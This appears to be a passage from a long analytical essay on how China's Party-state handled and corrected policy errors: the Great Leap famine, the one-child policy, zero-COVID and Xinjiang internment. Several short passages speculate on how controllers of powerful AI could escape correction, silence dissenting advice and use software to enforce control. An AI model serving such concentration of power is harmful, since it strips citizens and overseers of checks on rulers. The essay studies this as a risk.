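But during the reform era the Party needed its people to be productive. Chen and his colleagues write that after 1978 its leaders all agreed they had to restore their legitimacy by improving economic performance, and differed only about how. Su and Tao, more cynically, think Deng exaggerated the economic crisis to discredit Mao's loyalists. On either account, growth helped leaders win or keep power, and it required farmers and workers who wanted to work. If machines did the work and guarded the rulers, the rulers would no longer have that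 reason to share the gains.

How people became richer strengthens this objection. Most Chinese families escaped poverty by selling crops and earning wages. The Party had to let them keep what they earned, but it rarely had to give them anything. If AI drove wages down, letting people keep their earnings would no longer be enough, and the state would have to give money to hundreds of millions of people who produced nothing it needed. The Party has done less of this than of any other kind of sharing, and it is the kind Xi has criticised most.

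China has already been through mass layoffs, though on a smaller scale than AI might cause. In the late 1990s the government decided that state-owned firms employed far too many people, and within about six years the firms had laid off nearly 30 million of them. The state paid many of the laid-off workers a basic allowance and extended the minimum income scheme to cities across the country. When thousands of these workers in the north-eastern city of Liaoyang protested in 2002 over unpaid wages and corruption, local officials met some of their demands, and a court sent two of the organisers to prison for subversion. China was much poorer then, and most of those workers could hope to find other jobs.

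Retired farmers are a better test because China is now rich enough to treat them well. They produce little, they rarely protest, and factories do not need them. The Party does not let them starve, and it raises their pension most years, but the minimum pension is only about 1.7% of output per person. If the Party kept to that proportion in an economy ten times as rich, someone with no other income would get around 17,000 yuan a year, a little less than half of China's median income today.

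## The Great Leap famine and the one-child policy as errors left uncorrected

Twenty years before the reforms that made China richer, the Party caused the deadliest famine in history. Tens of millions of villagers starved between 1958 and 1962, most of them after the defence minister had warned Mao in writing that his policies were going wrong. The one-child policy, which the Party imposed in 1980, did its damage more slowly and lasted 35 years, although Chinese scholars objected to it from the start. Any controller of powerful AI will make mistakes too, so it matters why the Party took so long to correct these two.

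### From record harvests to empty kitchens

In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the Party and then turned on the critics. The Party branded nearly half a million people "rightists" and sent many of them to labour camps. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) reports that in 83 counties with suitable records, government officials made up 60% of the victims on average. The officials who kept their jobs knew that objecting to the state's grain purchases was one of the main grounds for the label.

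Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to overtake British industry within 15 years. By the end of the year nearly all peasants belonged to people's communes, most of which had several thousand households. The communes banned private grain stores and fed everyone in communal kitchens, so families had no food reserves of their own. About 41 million people left farm work within a year, many of them to make iron and steel in the countryside.

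Officials competed to report implausibly large harvests. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) reports that a commune in Henan claimed the equivalent of 15 tonnes of wheat per hectare in June 1958. By September, officials in Guangdong were claiming 450 tonnes of rice per hectare, about sixty times what Chinese rice fields yield today. All 22 provinces in the paper's data exaggerated that year's grain harvest, by amounts ranging from 13% in Jilin to 308% in Shandong.

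Leaders in Beijing knew that some of the reported grain harvest was false. In November Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier for agriculture, lowered the reported figures and told Mao to expect 425 million tonnes, or 375 million at worst. The true figure was about 200 million.

Mao and his colleagues now worried about having too much grain. In 1959 they cut the area planted with grain by almost a tenth. They also raised procurement, the grain that villages had to sell to the state at fixed prices, although that year's harvest was 15% smaller. Net grain exports reached 4.16 million tonnes in 1959 and were still about 2.7 million in 1960. At 200 kilos per person, the exports of those two years would have fed more than 30 million people for a year.

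When villages could not deliver grain, officials accused the peasants of hiding it and searched their homes. The London Review of Books review of *Tombstone*, Yang Jisheng's history of the famine, describes how people ate unripe crops in the fields and how militiamen stopped and beat those who tried to flee to the cities.

### The warning at Lushan

Party leaders met in July 1959 at Lushan, a mountain resort. Many people, including the participant who wrote Time's *No Dissent*, expected them to moderate the Great Leap. Mao had already been moderating it. Bernstein (2006), in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960*, found that in late 1958 Mao condemned the overwork and hunger that had killed peasants, and recognised that officials drove people so hard because they feared being labelled rightists.

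Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, then sent Mao a private letter that criticised the campaign's excesses and the false reports but did not mention famine. In a speech printed in the *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, Mao conceded some "petit-bourgeois fanaticism, but not all that much", and insisted that the masses still supported the Party. He had Peng dismissed and began a new campaign against "right opportunists", which eventually hit more than three million people. Bernstein shows that Mao also brought back the policies he had condemned a few months before and promoted them into the spring of 1960.

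Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed fewer than a million people in 1958, about 4 million in 1959, 10 million in 1960 and 2 million in 1961. At least two thirds of the victims therefore died after Mao rejected Peng's warning.

### Counting the dead

Those yearly figures add up to about 17 million deaths, near the bottom of the range of published estimates. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of 16.5, 30 and 45 million, and Wikipedia's *Great Leap Forward* gives 15 to 55 million. Many historians use a figure near 30 million, which *Did Peng Zhen Rebel Against Mao?* (Torigian, 2026) treats as an upper bound.

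Nobody counted famine deaths at the time, so demographers estimate how many people died in those years and subtract the number who would have died anyway. Both numbers are uncertain, because local offices left many deaths unregistered and the normal death rate had been falling quickly. In a population of 650 million, assuming a normal rate of 11 deaths per thousand people a year instead of 14 adds almost 6 million famine deaths over three years. The historian Frank Dikötter used local Party archives to estimate 45 million deaths, but critics think he set the normal rate too low.

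Monthly Review's *Did Mao Really Kill Millions in the Great Leap Forward?*, a defence of Mao, questions whether millions died. The 1990 census makes it very hard to believe that they didn't. Meng and colleagues found that it counted far fewer people born in 1959–61 than the trend would predict, which could partly reflect couples who had no children during the famine. But it also counted too few people born in 1954–58, and a drop in births during the famine can't explain that shortfall because these people were born before it began.

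### Why good farmland had more deaths

The government blamed the weather for the poor harvests. *The Great Leap Forward* (Li and Yang, 2005) compares provinces over time to estimate how much land, labour, weather and the workers' own food supply affected output. It attributes 61% of the fall in output to two policies: moving workers and land out of farming, and taking too much grain. Taking too much grain also hurt the next harvest, because peasants who had starved through the winter were too weak to grow a full crop. An earlier version, *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001), attributes more than 80% to the same two policies and 16% to the weather. The shares depend on the model, but policy is the main cause in both estimates.

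Even so, the smaller harvest left enough food to keep everyone alive. Meng and colleagues calculate that after the state had taken its share in 1959, the villages still had an average of 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimate that people needed 1,871 calories for hard work and healthy growth, and 804 to survive. So some places must have had far less food than others. Surprisingly, across 19 provinces, death rates during the famine were higher where the land produced more grain per person. This pattern held when the researchers checked it against weather, soil and census data, in case officials had falsified the harvest figures.

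"The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961" attributes the famine to the way the state set its grain quotas. The state took a larger share from more productive areas, fixed the amount in advance based on harvests two or more years old, and could not easily change it afterwards.

Suppose there are two villages of 100 people, each of which needs 20 tonnes of grain a year. The fertile village normally harvests 30 tonnes and the poor one 24. The state takes 8 tonnes from the fertile village and 2 from the poor one, which leaves both with 22. Then both harvests fall by 15%, to 25.5 and 20.4 tonnes, but the state takes the same amounts as before. The fertile village is left with 17.5 tonnes and the poor one with 18.4, so both are short of food and the fertile village is worse off. The state could have taken 5.9 tonnes in total, instead of 10, and left both villages with enough.

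Exaggerated harvest reports turn this shortage into starvation. Suppose the fertile village's leaders had reported 39 tonnes, 30% more than its normal harvest. The state, still intending to leave the village 22 tonnes, would have set the quota at 17. After the bad harvest, the villagers would have had 8.5 tonnes left, or about 835 calories per person per day.

Meng and colleagues estimate that inflexible quotas explain 32–43% of the famine deaths. Fan and colleagues doubt that the system was so rigid. After floods in 1954, Beijing cut Hubei's procurement from 1.95 million to 1.5 million tonnes and sent the province grain. Fan and colleagues think quotas stayed high in 1959 because Beijing did not believe the harvest had failed. The two explanations fit together, since an outdated quota does the most harm when nobody dares to report the problem.

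### Ambition and fear among officials

The best-known study of why some officials took so much grain is no longer safe to rely on. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) compared provinces led by full members of the Central Committee with provinces led by alternates, who had no vote. They found that alternates took about 3% more excess grain and that their provinces had about 1.1 more deaths per thousand people. They thought alternates tried harder because promotion to full membership brought large privileges, while full members had little chance of rising further. The American Political Science Review, which published the article, warned in a notice under the same title (2023) that errors may make its core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable.

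Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared leaders just above and just below the line between the two ranks and found a gap three times as large. This method is better in principle, but China had fewer than 30 provinces, so very few leaders can have been close to the line.

The study by He and Wu examines fear instead of ambition and has much more data. Among about 1,400 counties, those with more victims in the 1957 purge later exaggerated their harvests more, took more grain and had more deaths. A county with 226 victims instead of 55 was 11 percentage points more likely to leave its people below a subsistence ration, and its predicted death rate in a famine year was 28 per thousand instead of 26. He and Wu found the same pattern when they compared counties that the Communists had captured slightly earlier or later in the civil war, a difference in timing that affected the size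 of the purge. The small difference in death rates leaves out the effect of any fear that the purge spread to every county, since officials in a county with no victims could still read about it in the newspaper.

### Would a free press have saved them?

Fan and colleagues tried to infer who knew about the famine from who acted on it. Provincial leaders could send procured grain back to the villages, and by 1959 they were sending more to where the famine was worse. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, and it gave the worst-hit provinces no systematic relief until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that the provinces knew and Beijing did not. But Beijing's record would look the same if its leaders had known and carried on regardless. The cut in planting is better evidence of ignorance, because nobody expecting a famine would order less planting, though Mao proposed the cut in 1958,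 before the worst of the famine.

Mao probably did not know in early 1960 that millions were dying. But he knew the same policies had already starved people, and after Lushan few officials would risk telling him more. The head of the national statistics bureau advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their local leaders and to keep the real figures in case the central government ever asked for them.

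The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no major famine has ever happened in a functioning democracy with a free press. Reporters tell the government that people are starving, and elections make it dangerous for the government to do nothing. His main example is India, where a famine in Bengal killed about three million people under British rule in 1943 and no comparable famine has happened since independence. Sen noted that Mao accepted the part of this argument about information. In 1962 Mao told a meeting of officials that without democracy the leaders could not know what was going on below them, though he did not suggest that the people should be able to remove the leaders.

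Critics point to deadly food crises under elected governments, such as those in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, though these were much smaller. India also received huge American grain shipments in the 1960s. And China has avoided famine since 1962 without a free press, so there must be other ways to prevent it. Sen himself, writing with Jean Drèze, compared ordinary death rates in India and China in the 1980s. India's was higher, and nearly four million more Indians died each year than would have died at Chinese rates. About every eight years, this added up to as many deaths as the Chinese famine. Newspapers and voters seem to respond much better to sudden disasters than to permanent poverty.

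The Chinese famine was a sudden disaster, and the cover-up was crude. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders blocked the roads and intercepted thousands of letters. Mao did not hear about Xinyang until 24 October 1960. One independent newspaper with readers in Beijing could have exposed the deaths within weeks.

### How the Party changed course

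Mao no longer trusted his usual sources and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the second most powerful leader, spent several weeks in rural Hunan in the spring of 1961 and found out how bad the famine was. The Party closed the communal kitchens, let peasants grow food for themselves again, and sent about 20 million people from the cities back to the land. Grain imports rose from 66,000 tonnes in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961. The state's share of the harvest fell from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965.

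Deaths dropped steeply in 1961, even though villages had less food on average than in any of the three previous years. Relief on the 1961 scale would probably have saved most of the victims if it had come in 1959.

In January 1962 the leadership gathered some 7,000 officials to review what had happened. Schoenhals and Stone (1990), in *More Edited Records*, translated a part of Liu's speech there that the Party later left out of his official works. Liu admitted that many of the points in Peng's letter were correct and that a Politburo member had every right to send it. He still defended the purge, claiming that Peng had led a secret faction with foreign connections. He said that others who had expressed similar views "had a right to say these things" because they had no such faction.

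Liu was offering ordinary critics some protection while keeping Mao's support. But his distinction left the leader free to decide afterwards which critics had been honest and which had been plotting. Mao's supporters later used much the same accusation against Liu. Peng died in custody in 1974, and the Party cleared his name four years later, after Mao's death. In 1981 it officially conceded that its own errors were the main cause of the crisis, along with natural disasters and the Soviet Union's cancellation of contracts, but it did not say how many people had died.

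### One child per family

The one-child policy was based on much better mathematics than the Great Leap. *Just One Child* (2008), by Susan Greenhalgh, an American anthropologist who interviewed many of the people involved, traces the policy's origins. Mao's campaigns had ruined Chinese social science, but he had protected weapons research. Song Jian, a missile scientist, learned in Europe about models that treated population as a system to be steered, much like a rocket. He and his colleagues calculated that if women kept having three children each, China would have more than four billion people by 2080. They put the ideal population at 650 to 700 million, which would require most couples to stop at one child.

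Few officials could check these calculations, which came from a computer and from a man with great prestige. The arithmetic was sound, but it rested on the assumption that birth rates would stay high unless the state forced them down, and on an ideal population chosen using guesses about food, water and living standards. Fertility had already fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to under three by the end of the decade, during an earlier, often coercive campaign for later marriage and smaller families. Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a provincial Party school, argued in 1979 that two children, born late and well apart, would be enough. Greenhalgh describes how the scientists' numbers prevailed over objections about what the policy would do to peasant families.

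Those families needed sons to work the land and support them in old age, and many resisted. In 1983 alone, doctors carried out about 21 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them forced. The following year the Party softened the policy, and most provinces eventually let rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. Officials still fined parents, often more than a year's income, and sometimes forced women to have late abortions. Many couples aborted female foetuses, and by 2004 about 121 boys were born for every 100 girls.

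The Party says that birth control prevented 400 million births. Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Cai Yong argued in 2015 that this is a myth, because most of China's fertility decline came before 1980 and fertility also fell quickly in countries without such a policy, including Thailand. Daniel Goodkind replied in 2017 that China in 1970 was too poor and rural for fertility to have fallen so fast without pressure. Using other countries as a guide, he estimated that birth restrictions had made the population 360 to 520 million smaller by 2015. But Goodkind counted from 1971 and included the children that the missing people would have had, so the effect of the one-child rule itself could be much smaller.

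When the Party announced the one-child policy in 1980, it said that the problem might ease in 30 years and that a different policy would then be possible. It had evidence much sooner that a different policy could work. From 1985 Liang ran a trial in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi, where peasants could have two children if they waited. Yicheng's population grew more slowly than China's as a whole, but Beijing did not extend the trial to the rest of the country. The birth-control system employed hundreds of thousands of people, and local governments relied on the fines for part of their revenue.

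False data also helped keep the policy in place. The 2000 census implied only 1.2 children per woman, but officials knew that parents and village leaders hid births, so they adjusted the number up to about 1.8. The true figure was probably around 1.5. Tan Zhenlin had made the opposite mistake in 1958 by correcting too little for lying. Groups of Chinese demographers petitioned for change in 2004 and 2009. The Party allowed every couple two children from January 2016 and three from 2021, but births kept falling, and the population has shrunk every year since 2022.

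### What better machines would have changed

AI could have corrected the harvest figures. Analysts can now use satellite images and weather records to estimate a country's grain crop to within a few per cent, and any competent system would have rejected a reported yield of 450 tonnes of rice per hectare. Beijing could have adjusted each quota within weeks instead of relying on harvests from two years earlier. Using data from other Asian countries, a good forecasting model might also have predicted that Chinese birth rates would keep falling without a one-child limit.

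It is harder to say whether AI would have helped with the punishment of critics. Mao treated Peng's letter as an attack by a rival, and he might have taken the same criticism better from a machine, which has no faction or army. A leader could also question it in private and change his mind without anyone knowing he had been wrong. Mao's use of his bodyguards suggests that even he would sometimes have wanted this. But an aligned AI tells its controller unwelcome things only if the controller wants to hear them, and Mao might have ordered the engineers who built it to remove Peng's opinions. Even without such an order, the engineers would have had careers and families to protect, and after Lushan they would have been foolish to let the system repeat those opinions.

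Better information would also have made bad orders easier to enforce. Some peasants survived because they hid grain or ate the crops before the collectors came. If the fertile village in the example had hidden 3 tonnes, each person would have had 115 kilos for the year instead of 85. Under the one-child policy, village officials often left second daughters off the register, and John Kennedy and Yaojiang Shi argued in 2016 that many of China's "missing girls" were alive but unregistered. An AI able to detect Xiaogang's secret farming would also have found the hidden grain and the unregistered girls.

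The Party dropped both policies partly because they had begun to hurt the state. By the summer of 1960 Beijing and Tianjin had only days of grain left, and from 2012 the working-age population was shrinking. A ruler who no longer depended on workers might feel neither pressure.

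## COVID-19 as a test of decisions under Xi

The Party took about three years to abandon the Great Leap and 35 to abandon the one-child policy. In the COVID-19 pandemic, its leaders had to decide within days and could see many of the results within weeks. They hid the outbreak at first, then suppressed the virus better than almost any other large country. At the start of winter in late 2022, they suddenly gave up suppression with little preparation.

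### The weeks before the Wuhan lockdown

In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, began to see patients with an unfamiliar pneumonia. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warned former classmates about it in a private chat group. On 3 January the police made him sign a statement that he had spread false rumours. He caught the virus and died five weeks after signing the statement, aged 33.

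After the SARS outbreak of 2003, which officials had also covered up, the government built an online system for hospitals to report unusual infections directly to Beijing. But in Wuhan, local health officials got hospitals to clear cases with them first. China's disease-control centre registered no new cases from the city between 5 and 17 January, while Wuhan and its province held their annual political meetings. The mayor later said on state television that he could release information only with his superiors' permission.

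Officials in Beijing also kept quiet about the outbreak. As early as 6 January, health officials there closed the laboratory of a scientist who had sequenced the virus, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). On 14 January Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, held a secret teleconference with provincial officials, and a memo about it called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS (San Mateo Daily Journal). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China didn’t warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020) reports that so few warnings had reached the leadership that it became alarmed only after a case was confirmed in Thailand.

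Xi warned the public on 20 January. In the six days between the teleconference and his warning, Wuhan hosted a banquet for tens of thousands of people and millions began travelling for the Lunar New Year. The Columbian reports an estimate that more than 3,000 people had caught the virus by 20 January, and adds that many other governments also reacted slowly. The Chinese government denies suppressing information and says it reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) immediately.

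Six days is not long for a government facing an uncertain threat, but the commission was ordering preparations for a pandemic during those days, so ignorance cannot explain the silence. Once Xi had spoken, the authorities sealed off Wuhan within three days. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in 2020 that China would have had about two thirds fewer cases by the end of February if it had taken its measures a week earlier.

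### Two years with few deaths

The policy that followed became known as zero-COVID. Travellers from abroad spent two weeks or more in quarantine. When someone tested positive, officials traced their contacts and moved them into quarantine, tested whole districts, and sealed buildings or neighbourhoods until the cases stopped. A "health code" on each person's phone turned from green to yellow or red if the system classified them as a risk, and a red code kept them out of shops, trains and offices. For most of 2020 and 2021, these measures left most people in China freer to work and meet than people in Europe.

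They also kept people alive. Li (2025) collects the evidence in *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China*. In the first three months of 2020, the death rate was 56% higher than expected in three districts of Wuhan but did not rise in the rest of the country. China reported 4,820 COVID deaths for 2020 and 2021, and an outside model's estimate of excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) is about 17,900. That is roughly 1 death per 100,000 people, compared with a world average of 120. At the world average, China would have lost 1.7 million people. Even if the model's estimate is too low by a factor of ten, China did far better than most countries.

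### How China wasted 2022

The Omicron variant spread too fast for contact tracing. In the spring the authorities confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months. Some ran short of food, and some with other illnesses could not get into a hospital.

The Standing Committee meets about once a week, but in 2022 the Party published accounts of only three of its meetings. Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, found that Xi defended zero-Covid at all three. In March he told officials that "perseverance is victory" and promised to punish anyone who let the virus get out of control. In May, with Shanghai still locked down, he told them to struggle against all speech that questioned the policy. Pei argues that after this, an official who stocked up on fever medicine, added hospital beds or pressed old people to get vaccinated risked looking disloyal.

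By March 2022 only about half of people over 80 had received two vaccine doses, and about a fifth had received a third. Beijing never approved the foreign mRNA vaccines for the general public, although it let expatriates have them. Two doses of the Chinese vaccine CoronaVac prevented about 55% of deaths among people over 80, according to an estimate cited in *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026). But Martina McMenamin and colleagues found that during Hong Kong's Omicron wave, three doses of either CoronaVac or the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine prevented about 98% of severe and fatal cases. Failing to give old people a third dose of the Chinese vaccine therefore probably caused more deaths than refusing the foreign ones.

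Hong Kong's wave in early 2022 had also shown the danger of leaving older people under-vaccinated. Before it, only 49% of people over 60 there had received two doses, compared with 90% in Australia. *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Hong Kong had 1,166 deaths per million people in the worst 52 days, against 137 in Australia. The mainland had nine months to act on this warning, but by late November only about 40% of its people over 80 had received a third dose.

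### The protests and the exit

The Party congress ended on 22 October 2022. On 11 November the government published 20 measures that loosened the rules a little. In response, the city of Shijiazhuang ended compulsory testing, then brought it back a week later as cases rose. Most other cities kept their lockdowns.

On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people by the official count. Many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the residents or delayed the fire engines, which officials denied. That weekend people protested in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and on many university campuses. They held up blank sheets of paper to mock the censors, and in Shanghai some called on Xi to resign. Kathy Huang points out in *Did China's Street Protests End Harsh COVID Policies?* that Chinese protesters usually blame local officials,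 but these protesters attacked a central policy.

Guangzhou ended its citywide lockdown on 1 December, and Tianjin and Beijing soon followed. On 7 December the government published ten further measures that lifted most restrictions. By 19 January about nine in ten people in China had caught the virus, according to the disease-control centre's household survey. Pharmacies sold out of fever medicine, and hospitals and crematoriums could not cope.

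Officials gave in to the protesters' main demand but also punished protesters. On 28 November the Party's security chief told the police and courts to crack down on "hostile forces". Cao Zhixin, a young book editor who had gone to a vigil in Beijing, spent four months in detention. In January 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced Chen Pinlin, who had made a documentary about the protests, to three and a half years in prison.

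### Counting the deaths

The government reported about 83,000 COVID deaths in hospitals by 9 February 2023. This count excludes deaths at home, and the authorities defined COVID deaths narrowly. China has not published monthly death registrations for the whole country, so researchers have had to estimate the rest indirectly.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, used obituaries of current and retired staff at three universities, two in Beijing and one in Harbin. Deaths at the Beijing universities in December were about five times the expected number. The researchers extended the result to the whole country using the increase in each province's online searches for words such as "crematorium". They estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in two months, with a range of 0.71 to 4.43 million, which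 is wide partly because the method relied on 203 deaths.

Jha, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Excess deaths in China during SARS-CoV-2 viral waves in 2022–2023*, asked 8,004 adults about deaths in their families. They found that the death rate among people over 60 had roughly doubled, which would mean about 1.35 million excess deaths, but again the survey recorded only a few hundred deaths. Du and colleagues estimated 1.41 million from infection rates, vaccination records and the known risk of dying at each age. Huang, Li and Yin (2023), in *Inferring China’s excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used only searches for funeral terms and produced the lowest national estimate, 713,000 excess deaths.

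The best direct evidence comes from one district of Shanghai, where Fung and colleagues report that officials registered 20,990 deaths in eleven weeks, when about 7,650 would have been normal. One district cannot represent China, but its records make the official national figure impossible to believe as a full count. A national total of 1 to 1.5 million deaths seems most likely, since two quite different methods support that range.

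Huang and colleagues also estimate that 1.48 million fewer people than usual died during the zero-COVID years, which would mean that the policy saved lives overall, even counting the deaths after the exit. The estimate is doubtful because lockdowns stopped many families from holding funerals, so searches for wreaths may have fallen even if deaths did not. China's official totals also show no such drop, with about 10 million deaths in 2020, as in the years before.

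### China on the same scale as other countries

In *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) calculated excess deaths for 34 countries by extending each country's pre-pandemic trend. China is not among them, but one can divide the national estimates by China's population and add the small number for 2020 and 2021.

| Place | Excess deaths per 100,000 people, 2020–22 | 2020–24 |
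|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | −21 | −35 |
| Australia | 81 | 158 |
| Germany | 212 | 261 |
| England and Wales | 268 | 366 |
| United States | 405 | 431 |
| Italy | 443 | 529 |
| China | about 50 to 135 (to early 2023) | no comparable estimate |

At the American death rate for 2020–22, China would have lost about 5.7 million people, more than even the top of Xiao and colleagues' range, 4.43 million. On deaths alone, China did about as well as Australia and much better than the United States or most of Europe, though counting later waves in 2023 and 2024 would raise its toll somewhat.

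The exit still caused a great many avoidable deaths. If China's wave had been only as deadly as Australia's worst 52 days, about 190,000 people would have died instead of the 1.41 million in Du and colleagues' model. This comparison overstates the difference because Australia had more deaths in later waves. But Australia and New Zealand had begun to reopen about a year earlier, so their people avoided lockdowns in 2022 as well as most of the deaths.

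### Why the exit came so late and so suddenly

Medical caution was a good reason not to reopen in the spring of 2022. A model by Jun Cai and colleagues, published that May, projected that if Omicron spread freely, about 1.55 million people would die and peak demand for intensive care would reach nearly 16 times China's capacity. But the same researchers explained how to reopen more safely, by vaccinating the old and stocking antiviral drugs. Waiting saves lives only if the government uses the time to prepare, and third doses would have been worth giving however dangerous Omicron turned out to be.

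Weak hospitals were also a problem, but more money could have strengthened them. Pei cites an estimate that another year of mass testing and quarantine centres would have cost 700 billion yuan, or about $100 billion. China could have used some of the money it spent on testing healthy people to train nurses and equip intensive care wards.

The public was another obstacle. Asialink's *China After Zero-COVID* argues that a government that had spent years describing the virus as deadly could not easily tell people to live with it. Many old people also distrusted the vaccines. In July 2022 Beijing's city government announced a vaccination requirement for entering crowded venues, then dropped it within days after complaints. Officials were willing to lock people in their homes but not to insist on vaccination, because their superiors punished them for outbreaks and not for low vaccination rates.

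The incentives of local officials might also explain why zero-COVID collapsed so quickly. The Diplomat's *How Beijing Accidentally Ended the Zero COVID Policy* (2023), which draws on interviews with local cadres, argues that Beijing wanted to loosen restrictions gradually. Local officials enforced the lockdowns too harshly while they thought Xi wanted lockdowns. When the December measures convinced them that he had changed his mind, they rushed to drop all restrictions, including the home quarantine that Beijing still required. On this account, nobody in Beijing decided to let the virus spread through the whole country in a few weeks.

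Pei thinks Xi did decide, probably at an unannounced meeting on 27 November. That morning a commentary in the Party's main newspaper promised to maintain zero-COVID "unswervingly", and the next day a commentary under the same pen name did not mention the policy. According to The Spectator Australia, Xinhua, the state news agency, dates the change to a meeting on 10 November, before the protests. The two accounts of the exit are partly compatible, since Xi could have ordered a faster loosening and local officials could then have abandoned controls in disorder. But the central government also dismantled the national testing system in December, and without tests no city could have maintained even limited controls.

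Xi's personal stake best explains the timing. He had presented zero-COVID as proof that China's system was better than the West's, and a large outbreak before the October congress would have embarrassed him just as he took a third term. The government first loosened the policy three weeks after the congress closed. On 29 November, two days after the protests, it announced a new campaign to vaccinate people over 80, though it could have done so in March.

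Standing Committee papers could settle much of this. If they showed that health officials had proposed a vaccination drive in the spring and that Xi had rejected or ignored it, his stake in the policy would be the main cause. If he had ordered one and the provinces had neglected it, local incentives would matter more. City records could also show whether lockdowns became harsher before the congress in places with the same number of cases, and harsher still where the local leader hoped for promotion. If so, political motives must have influenced the lockdowns more than medical ones.

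How much the protests mattered is also uncertain. Pei calls them secondary, because the police could have crushed them and the policy was already failing. Deng Yuwen, a former editor of a Party journal, told the South China Morning Post that they were a major factor (*How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*). They almost certainly led the government to end zero-Covid sooner. It is harder to say whether that helped, because a slower exit would have saved more lives only if the government had used the extra months better than it had used the previous nine.

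### From a virus to AI

China's response to the pandemic suggests that it could act very quickly against a dangerous AI system once Xi was convinced of the danger. The government sealed off Wuhan in three days and could probably shut down the country's data centres faster than that. It has also shown that it will accept large economic losses to prevent a disaster. The United States might find these advantages hard to match.

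The hard part of getting the party to act on a dangerous AI system would be convincing Xi. The reporting system built after SARS was supposed to carry warnings past local officials, but officials in Wuhan obstructed it. Beijing took the outbreak seriously only after a patient was found in Thailand. A dangerous AI system being tested in a laboratory might produce no similar evidence abroad. An engineer who knew about the danger would remember Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor whom police reprimanded for warning colleagues about the virus. Investigators had the police withdraw the reprimand only after he died.

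The Party also changed its policy without admitting a mistake. Officials stopped using the phrase "dynamic zero-COVID", and in February 2023 the Standing Committee called the exit from the policy a miracle in human history. A Chinese official who wanted to learn from 2022 would have to start by contradicting that statement. Britain, by contrast, has held a long public inquiry into its failures. The United States has not held a comparable one, but American researchers and journalists can publish what they find.

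This may be tolerable for a policy that can be reversed. Infections kept rising regardless of what officials reported, so Xi could be wrong about Omicron for most of a year and still change course, though after terrible harm. If he released an AI system that could not be recalled, or gave one permanent control of the police, he might discover the mistake just as quickly but be unable to correct it.

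In several cities, neighbourhood workers facing angry crowds also helped the protesters by opening the gates themselves. People living under more capable AI might not get such help, because software would open the gates only if its controllers wanted it to. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou had already tried using health-code software to stop people from protesting about money they had lost in failed banks. They turned the codes of more than 1,300 people red, although those people posed no health risk. After a public outcry, the city punished five of the officials responsible.

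People in China could also see that other countries had reopened. During the November protests, viewers of the football World Cup in Qatar noticed crowds without masks, and state television began to cut away from the crowds. If the Party had a decisive advantage and other governments copied its policies or depended on its AI, Chinese citizens would have fewer foreign examples from which to learn that their own government was wrong.

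## Mass internment and surveillance in Xinjiang

China's pandemic controls applied to everyone and lasted about three years. In Xinjiang, a region in the far north-west, the Party has kept much harsher controls on part of the population for about ten years. Xinjiang is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people of nearly 12 million, and to smaller groups such as the Kazakhs. These groups had almost no means of resisting, so the Party faced little restraint there.

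### From riots to camps

In July 2009 police broke up a Uyghur protest in Urumqi. Uyghurs then rioted and killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese, who make up about 92% of China's population. From 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several cities, including 31 people at Kunming railway station in March 2014. Two months later bombers killed 39 people at a market in Urumqi, and the government announced a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism.

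The campaign grew far larger after August 2016, when Chen Quanguo became Xinjiang's Party secretary. He had previously run Tibet, where he built small police stations on street corners throughout the towns. In a leaked 2018 speech, described by the researcher Adrian Zenz in ChinaFile, Chen told officials that Xi had sent him "to make a stable Xinjiang arise". His five-year plan began with stabilising the region in 2017 and ended with "comprehensive stability" in 2021.

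In 2017 the police began sending huge numbers of people, without trial, to what officials called vocational training centres. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists obtained the secret manual for running them, which Zhu Hailun, the region's security chief, had approved. Staff had to double-lock the dormitory doors, watch the "students" during toilet breaks and keep them for at least a year. Detainees earned points for "ideological transformation". The manual also required good hygiene and a weekly phone call home, but former detainees say that staff often ignored such rules, and many describe beatings, torture or rape. Tursunay Ziavdun, who spent 11 months in a camp, recalled that before her arrest neighbours greeted each other with surprise that they were still there. The government did not admit that the centres existed until October 2018.

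The authorities had closed most of the camps by late 2019, according to the Xinjiang Victims Database's *Life after prison?* (2026). Some detainees went home and others went to supervised factory jobs. But beginning in 2017, courts also sentenced roughly half a million people to prison, often with evidence copied from one case to the next.

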